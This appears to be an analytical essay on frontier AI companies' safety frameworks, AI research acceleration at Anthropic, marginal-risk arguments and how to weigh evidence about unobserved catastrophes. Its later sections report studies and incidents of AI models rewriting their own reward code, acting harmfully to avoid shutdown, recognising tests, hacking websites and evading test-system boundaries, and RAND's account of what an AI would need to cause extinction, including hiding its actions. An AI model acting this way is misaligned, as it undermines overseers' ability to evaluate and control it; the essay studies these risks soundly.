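In this example with invented numbers, a company decides that a model would be dangerous if it matched a specialist's knowledge of handling viruses. Specialists answer 60 of 100 test questions correctly, so the company sets its threshold at 60. A model that scores 45 gets the ordinary safeguards. When a later model scores 63, the company does two things before releasing it. It adds filters that block dangerous requests, and it improves security for the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run it.

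Companies apply capability thresholds without estimating how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die. This makes the method practical, but the score reflects only one of the factors in expected harm. If the number of people who want to release a virus tripled, the risk would roughly triple, but the score would stay the same.

A threshold also concerns inherent risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes its levels as those at which a model could cause severe harm without additional mitigations. Whether the residual risk is acceptable depends on the safeguards, which can fail even if the model doesn't change. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*,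 the company also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February.

The testing step has become less mechanical. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold margin of scale between the models it tested and the danger level. In 2024 the company replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because its best tests changed too often to specify in advance. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A written argument can draw on more evidence than a test score, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

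### The rules at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in its present form, version 3.4, on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- AI that can replace the few experts who could develop new weapons of this sort, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19;
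- AI with enough access, independence and capacity for deception that it could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely;
- AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in sensitive fields, for now assessed only for AI research itself.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy tied each capability threshold to required safeguards, and that the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put them in place in time. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following unilaterally. For automated AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with full access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

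OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that this framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

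Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, adds Tracked Capability Levels in some fields. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers the update an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
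|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | High and Critical | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | None | High and Critical | Yes |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Yes |
| Misaligned AI | One threshold | Research topic only | Combined with AI research |
| Manipulation | None | Removed in 2025 | Added in 2025 |

A model with expert hacking skills can therefore cross a threshold in OpenAI's framework, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for those skills. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the omission odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough. Part of the explanation is that the two companies judge severity differently. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic"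 for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. A cyberattack that cost $300 billion and killed nobody would meet OpenAI's definition but might not meet Anthropic's.

### One acceleration, three thresholds

All three companies worry about AI that speeds up AI research, because faster progress could bring every other danger sooner, but they word their triggers differently. Google DeepMind's wording here is from September 2025.

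| Company | Trigger based on pace | Trigger based on automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of AI, and likely to accelerate further | Models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost |
| OpenAI, High | None | Every researcher in effect gains a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
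| OpenAI, Critical | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | An AI research scientist better than any human |
| Google DeepMind | Use of the model makes progress "substantially" faster than in the past | The model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost |

A model that made a company's progress 2.2 times as fast, with the trend still steepening, would cross Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's, but would fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. A speed-up to 1.5 times the old pace would clearly not meet Anthropic's threshold, while Google DeepMind could argue that it did or did not meet its own, which uses the word "substantially" without giving a number. A model that could replace every researcher at three times their cost would be cheap enough for Anthropic's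 threshold but probably not for Google DeepMind's.

Anthropic's "twice the rate" is also more demanding than it sounds, because yearly gains multiply. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Twice the rate means two such years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would be enough only if it sped up progress that much.

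The comparison must also hold against two baselines: the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help. If other sources of progress dried up, so that the pace without AI would fall by half, and AI brought it back to its old level, AI would have doubled progress relative to the first baseline, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic clarified this in July 2026, reasoning that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement rather than a steady pace.

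Before the July change, Anthropic had reworded the same threshold in April and narrowed the one for new biological weapons in May. Mowshowitz expects that if any leading company's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way around it. He thinks companies need some freedom to relax rules that turn out to be wrong, but should need much stronger reasons to do so when a decision is pending. Anthropic's next risk report assessed its models as of a date one week after the July wording took effect. The change makes reports from before and after July harder to compare, but the timing doesn't show that Anthropic made it for convenience, since the company published its reasons and a comparison with the old text.

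### Which risks can have a threshold?

OpenAI admits a risk to its tracked categories only if it passes five tests. The risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" means that people could not have caused the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021. "Instantaneous or irremediable" means that the harm is felt at once, or that nobody can feasibly undo it. Applied to three cases, the tests give roughly these results:

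| Test | AI-assisted pandemic | Mass political persuasion | Slow loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | In part | In part | Hardly |
| Severe | Yes | Hard to show | Yes, but not in deaths |
| Net new | Yes, for novices | Disputed | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Usually not | Perhaps, but only late |

Slow harm to institutions fails mainly on the last test. Each month's damage is small and looks reversible, so the harm may become irremediable before anyone can attribute that to a single model. The measurability test excludes still more risks because they are hard to test, regardless of their size.

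OpenAI's tests suit their purpose. A threshold is useful when a company can detect a danger before release and correcting a mistake afterwards would be too late. If a chatbot slightly weakens trust in elections, the company can change it the next month, and the problem may need a response from schools, broadcasters and electoral authorities anyway. But slow harms like this still have to be managed by some other method. Otherwise, each company can stay within all its own thresholds while nobody assesses the combined effect of their products.

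OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included persuasion as a risk category, with a Critical level for content that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. The company removed the category in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying through its terms of service, and watch for violations after release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but not that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. When he asked OpenAI's model o3 to evaluate the company's reasoning, its response recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject of research.

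New laws then led OpenAI to address manipulation again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, two of the four risks that the Code requires signatories to assess. OpenAI added this document for regulators and kept its older framework as the foundation. Neither of those two risks includes mass unemployment or people's growing dependence on AI, so slow institutional harm remained largely uncovered.

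By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a Critical Capability Level in September 2025 for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A framework can therefore set a threshold for manipulation, though manipulation is harder to test than knowledge of viruses. The level still concerns a model's effect on the people who talk to it, so a whole society's knowledge could slowly decline without any model reaching that level.

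### "Low" and "very low"

The companies state the conclusions of their assessments in words rather than numbers. OpenAI judges whether a model has reached High or Critical capability and whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Google DeepMind describes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Anthropic rates the remaining risk for each type of danger rather than giving only a yes-or-no answer.

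Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, assessed the company's models as of 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The assessment included Model 2, which Anthropic was using internally and did not plan to release.

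The rating rests on a series of verbal claims, including that severe, unnoticed misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This wording is consistent with a 1 per cent chance of such misalignment and a 70 per cent chance of stopping the harm, which together give a 0.3 per cent chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail against it. It is also consistent with chances of 10 and 55 per cent, which give 4.5 per cent, fifteen times as much.

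Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's claims, taken at face value, would have supported a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" because it might be wrong about them. He agrees with that choice but doubts several of the claims. He argues that if severe misalignment has gone unnoticed, Anthropic's understanding of its models must already be badly wrong, which makes successful mitigation less likely. He also points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended open internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. The late discovery is a serious objection to any argument that relies on monitors noticing trouble quickly.

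Outside reviews can test this reasoning, within limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A veto right is still a weakness, because the public would probably never learn of a blocked review.

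### Has AI research doubled its pace?

In the public version of the August report's section on automated research, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible.

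In May, METR (2026) found that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. For the August report, METR had access to the private version and much other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and judged that the public wording understated the speed-up. In the policy's example, 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference too small for any measurement of AI progress to detect.

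METR also made its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They compared progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Measure | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |
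| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR roughly guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. That share matters because the policy compares the current pace with both the earlier pace and the pace Anthropic would have seen without AI. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. The actual pace is then only 1.67 times the pace without AI, and the threshold requires 2, so a company can double its pace of improvement without reaching the threshold. If AI had supplied the whole increase, the same pace would be enough.

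On 10 November Anthropic announced, in an amended prospectus for its planned share offering, that it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a document published a day earlier for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, stated Anthropic's view that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy's phrase "observe or expect" covers a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed.

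Allowing expectations makes sense because a benchmark measures a model after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for the results will add safeguards too late. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. The prospectus doesn't specify which future models it means, how much acceleration the company expects, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is a real danger if acceleration is the worry, but the redactions leave the public to take the conclusion on trust.

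Companies have incentives both for and against declaring a threshold met. A company that does so takes on extra work and invites scrutiny, which is a reason to believe it. But when the declaration appears in a prospectus, investors may like the idea of research that speeds itself up, and lawyers would rather disclose a risk too early than too late.

Meeting the threshold does not commit Anthropic to a general pause. Its plans include logging all critical AI development work and searching the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, pursuing ambitious security research, and improving the tests of its filters. It must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report covering a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. It is unclear whether this requirement applies yet, because the determination doesn't identify a model and Anthropic doesn't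 think its newest released model qualifies.

### The dispute over marginal risk

Companies can also defend a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. Critics object that the accepted level of risk then rises over time, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the existing risk is 100 expected deaths a year, and companies may release any model that adds no more than 10 per cent to the risk at the time. The risk could reach 259 expected deaths a year after ten releases and 673 after twenty, without anyone having decided that those levels were acceptable.

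Fortune reported that under its 2025 framework, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The company had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly announce that it was adjusting its requirements, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

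Anthropic gives the fullest reply to the critics. It argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If a careful company stops while others continue, in its view, the least careful developers determine the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. In the July policy, Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

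The argument that a careful developer should continue because less careful rivals will is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already use an unprotected model, an equally capable one with filters gives them little they don't have. With loss of control, each developer's systems add a separate chance of disaster. Suppose a careful developer's systems have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's have an independent 5 per cent chance. The total risk is 5.95 per cent if both continue, compared with 5 per cent if the careful developer stops. Continuing makes the world safer only if it lowers the rival's risk to below about 4 per cent, for example because the rival adopts the careful developer's safety methods. That could happen, but a company that uses the argument ought to show that it is happening.

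Anthropic's policy includes some protection against drift. The company must report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and acknowledge when that risk is significant even if its own contribution is small. When it relies on a marginal-risk argument in a dangerous environment, it must compare its safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

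The policy also makes two promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk, it will match them or wait. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions hold. Neither promise applies in the most likely case, where competitors are close behind and their safeguards are uncertain.

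A simpler protection is to fix the baseline at a date. OpenAI's "net new" test compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons compares it with the best AI models of 2023. These baselines stay the same however many dangerous models competitors release. The decisions that follow can still shift, because a company can admit that its model crosses the threshold and still argue that releasing it changes little.

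On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is some evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to hold back on its own. But pausing general release doesn't by itself prevent a company from using new models in its own research, and the threshold Anthropic had just met concerns that use.

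### Grades for companies

Some outside organisations grade the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts give companies letter grades. SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates how well developed the companies' risk management is. These grades measure a company's practices and, to a large extent, what it has published about them. They include no estimate of how likely or how severe a catastrophe would be.

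A company can therefore earn a better grade while posing a greater risk. Suppose one company has excellent procedures and a model with a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a disaster, while another has hardly any procedures and an old, weak model with a 0.01 per cent chance. The first company deserves the better grade but poses a hundred times the risk. Similarly, if every company improved from a C to a B while its models became ten times as dangerous, the index would show progress.

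Disclosure also makes companies harder to grade. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for voluntarily revealing alarming information in August. Marking the company down for the contractor exchanges gives its competitors a reason to hide similar failures, but ignoring the exchanges overlooks a safeguard that was off for eleven months. Grading the failure and the company's honesty about it separately would avoid this problem and show customers and regulators which of the two had improved.

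## Evidence about events that have never happened

Forecasts, risk models and capability thresholds all deal with disasters that nobody has observed. Some sceptics conclude that claims about human extinction from AI are not scientific and can be ignored. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs one such argument, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, premise by premise. Its core is roughly this:

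1. A claim about the world deserves weight only if someone can test it.
2. Nobody can test the claim that AI could cause human extinction.
3. The claim therefore deserves no weight.

### Does a claim need a test?

Requiring a test is a good defence against claims that fit any outcome. A prediction that AI will "eventually" destroy humanity can never be proved wrong, because there is always more time. Adding a date helps only a little. Nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction of extinction. Humanity's survival to 2040 would refute a prediction of certain extinction by then, but it would hardly count against a prediction of a 5 per cent chance.

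As a general rule, though, the demand is too strict, because people often have to decide before anyone can run the test. In 1986 engineers warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. NASA launched it anyway, and it broke apart, killing all seven people on board. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that these engineers had no large statistical trials either. It argues that rough probabilities based on expert judgement are unavoidable when doing nothing is an option. The comparison makes the case for AI risk look somewhat stronger than it is, since the engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier flights and knew how the failure would happen. But NASA would still have been wrong to give their warning no weight.

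Andreessen also thinks that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. How much proof a claim needs depends on how unlikely it was to begin with, and the two sides disagree about that. He also sees a contradiction in imagining an AI that is capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following derails it. This objection works against some stories about AI, but not against the idea that a capable system could understand what its developers want and pursue something else.

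### Testing the steps instead of the outcome

Nobody can test a claim about extinction itself, but researchers can test some of the steps that would lead to it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the initial failure, its spread, the failure of protective barriers, and the loss of any realistic way to recover. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether an AI system disobeys instructions or gets around a barrier, but not whether humanity would recover from a worldwide collapse.

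Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. If a pathway has four steps, and each has a 10 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole pathway has a 0.01 per cent chance. Proof that one step is certain raises this to only 0.1 per cent, while proof that one is impossible reduces it to zero, however likely the others are. Convincing evidence that a step cannot happen can therefore count strongly against a pathway, but only if the pathway needs that step.

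### How little a clean record proves

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that 60 years of AI research have produced neither strategic misalignment nor recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly makes itself more capable. It argues that this should make people think a near-term existential catastrophe is less likely.

The absence of an expected sign is stronger evidence the more likely the sign was to have appeared by now. Suppose someone puts the chance that the danger is real at 20 per cent. If a real danger would have had a 50 per cent chance of producing a sign by now, and none has appeared, the estimate should fall to 11 per cent. If that chance was only 5 per cent, the estimate should fall to just over 19 per cent. The second calculation fits most of those 60 years, because the programs of the 1980s weren't capable of dangerous self-improvement or scheming. The record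 has also changed since 2025. METR found that AI has helped Anthropic to roughly double its pace of improvement, which is a step towards recursive self-improvement but falls short of it.

General-purpose AI has been in wide public use for about four years, since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, without causing a catastrophe. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is a constant *p*, the chance of four years without one is (1 − *p*)⁴, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 53 per cent. So at 95 per cent confidence, four years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly chances above about 53 per cent.

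| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly chance still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and hardly anyone thinks the yearly chance has been near 53 per cent. They show that the record can't settle whether the chance is 1 per cent a year or 0.001 per cent. They also don't account for how much less capable the earlier systems were.

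### Only survivors keep records

Even a very long record would be less reassuring about extinction than the table suggests. If 1,000 inhabited planets each ran an experiment with a 90 per cent chance of destroying the planet, about 100 would survive, and historians on each would find a perfect safety record. If the experiment were harmless, historians on all 1,000 planets would find the same record. This is a selection effect, because the outcome determines whether anyone survives to observe it.

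The effect once weakened an official safety argument. The safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying Earth or the stars. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recounts that the collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that Earth's survival proves little, since nobody could have observed the alternative. They repaired the argument with estimates of when planets form. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but Earth formed relatively late. They concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

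Philosophers disagree about how widely this reasoning applies. In an example from John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and they all miss. Only a living prisoner can wonder why, but it still seems reasonable to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same logic, humanity's survival might be some evidence that past dangers were small. The selection effect is also much weaker for disasters short of extinction. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would leave billions to record it, so the absence of AI disasters on that scale is evidence that they are unlikely, though four years without one is only weak evidence.

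### When the argument itself may be wrong

If the record can't establish that a risk is tiny, a calculation might seem able to. But the result of a calculation holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord and colleagues express this with a formula in which *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a developer calculates that a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Reviewers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument contains a serious error, and that if it does, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent. The overall chance is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 9,900. This is about a hundred times the developer's figure, and 99 per cent of it comes from the possibility of error.

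| Calculated risk | Chance of a serious error | Risk if there is one | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1% | 0.0101% |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1% | 0.0100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.0011% |
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 9.9% |
| 99.99% | 10% | 20% | 92% |

Lowering the calculated probability a thousandfold barely changes the overall risk estimate, while checking the argument well enough to make errors ten times less likely cuts that estimate almost tenfold. The formula also lowers extremely high estimates, so someone who puts the chance of doom at 99.99 per cent, as Roman Yampolskiy has, needs an argument that is almost certainly free of errors.

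An error rate of 1 per cent is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also cite studies in which hospital staff gave the wrong drug dose about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. The mistake can be in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. Engineers lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test left one reaction out of their model, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin calculated that Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. AI risk models rest on no theory as well tested as nuclear physics, so their error rate is probably higher.

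If an estimate of one in a million is wrong, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. For moderate estimates, an error could equally mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues respond to the objection that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that with no plausible mechanism in either direction, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out.

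The hardest number to estimate is the risk of disaster if a safety argument is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The reasoning is far more likely than that to contain a flaw, and nobody knows what the risk would be if it did. The best remedy is to add independent arguments. If two safety arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01 per cent. The collider's later safety analysis used three arguments in sequence. Black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they shouldn't be able to lose their electric charge. If they can lose it, dense stars, which still exist, would have been destroyed long ago.

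### Tests of what models can do

Capability tests are the most plentiful indirect evidence about AI. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on tests of more than 30 systems and found that AI matched or surpassed human experts in a growing number of domains. Such results should raise likelihood estimates for any step in a pathway that requires expert skill. They don't show whether anyone will use the skill to do harm, or whether a system would use it without being asked.

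A high score is also better evidence of a model's abilities than a low score is of its limits. A model that solves a hard problem has shown that it can, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or more attempts. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not establish that the models provided such help, so the safeguards were a precaution.

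### Experiments on misaligned behaviour

Other experiments examine what models do when they have a chance to misbehave. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three raters judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use.

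They rated the evidence for six of the properties "weakly plausible", including strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how it is scored. They rated the evidence on whether models can copy themselves and keep running without human help "speculative", because one study was evidence for this ability and one was evidence against it. They rated the evidence for situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control.

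The experiments mainly show that a behaviour can occur. In one, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote the code that calculated their own rewards, which nobody had trained them to do. They did this less than 1 per cent of the time, but further training did not eliminate it. In another experiment, 16 models faced shutdown in an invented crisis, and some took harmful actions to prevent it. The scenario offered no harmless way for a model to keep its goal, so the result may reflect the design as much as the models. Assessors cannot use either experiment to estimate how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

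Under the grading rules, no number of weak studies counts as strong evidence. Strategic deception, with seven assessments, gets the same label as unintended goals, with one. If the seven have different flaws, together they should count for more than any one of them. However, Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null results.

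No study received the top mark for how well its results carry over to real use, and some may never receive it, because a fully realistic test of whether a dangerous system would escape has to give it a real chance to escape. Uuk and colleagues call this a ceiling on the evidence researchers can responsibly gather, so a "weakly plausible" rating could persist even if the danger were real.

### Models that recognise a test

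The rating for situational awareness is probably out of date, since it covers models released up to mid-2025. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 newer models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-source families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and reports the ability among them too.

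A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or behave differently because of it. *SayDo* (2026) examined AI models controlling simulated robots in hazardous tasks. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. If the suspicion caused the difference, tests would understate the danger in real use. But the model may have grown suspicious in the more obviously dangerous episodes, and the effect was not systematic. In one episode, the model wrote that the expected response to the test might be to refuse, then that it was probably to do the task, and it went ahead.

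Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and a safe model passes the test 95 per cent of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 20 to about 3 per cent. If a dangerous model recognises the test and passes 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 19 per cent. Recognising the test can also make a model look worse than it is, because it may misbehave when it can tell that its actions have no real consequences.

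Andreessen's objection does apply to anyone who treats a failed test as proof of danger and a passed test as proof of deception. By the rules of probability, if failing a test would raise the estimate of danger, passing it must lower it at least slightly.

### Incidents nobody planned

Real incidents avoid part of this problem because nobody designed them to produce the behaviour. The AI Security Institute describes a hacking test that was impossible to complete because the institute had set it up wrongly. The model tried to cheat so persistently that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's test systems. This triggered a security alert but caused no damage. The OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face in 2026 and the three incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked websites were also unplanned.

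These incidents should raise estimates of how often systems cross boundaries that their developers thought were secure. Anthropic's three incidents came from 141,006 runs with unintended internet access, a rate of about one in 47,000, or about 21 per million runs. The incidents also provide evidence about how well people monitor these systems. The institute's alarm worked, but Anthropic discovered its incidents only in a later review.

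They are much weaker evidence about AI seeking power over people. The institute's model was trying to complete its task, which is very different from trying to disempower anyone. Incident counts also omit incidents that went unnoticed or unreported.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In a RAND study published in 2025, three researchers examined what it would take to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered three physical routes to extinction.

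- **Nuclear war.** Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.
- **Pandemics.** A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could plausibly come close to killing everyone, but AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
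- **Climate change.** Carbon dioxide alone would not make the whole planet uninhabitable. Much stronger industrial greenhouse gases could, if AI arranged their production on a huge scale without anyone stopping it.

The team concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause but not impossible, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without human support.

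The study should lower estimates of the risk of sudden extinction, especially from nuclear war. It provides little evidence about how likely AI is to attempt extinction, because the team asked only whether an attempt could succeed. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that a superintelligent system would not be limited to three routes that people have thought of. It also argues that an AI would take control first. That may require few deaths. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

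This is a strong objection to using the study to estimate existential risk, since a permanent loss of control would be existential even if everyone survived. But it doesn't refute RAND's narrower conclusion about the physical routes. An AI would still face the earlier difficulty of getting all countries to surrender, and one country's surrender to an invading army is weak evidence about whether they would.

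### Safety cases

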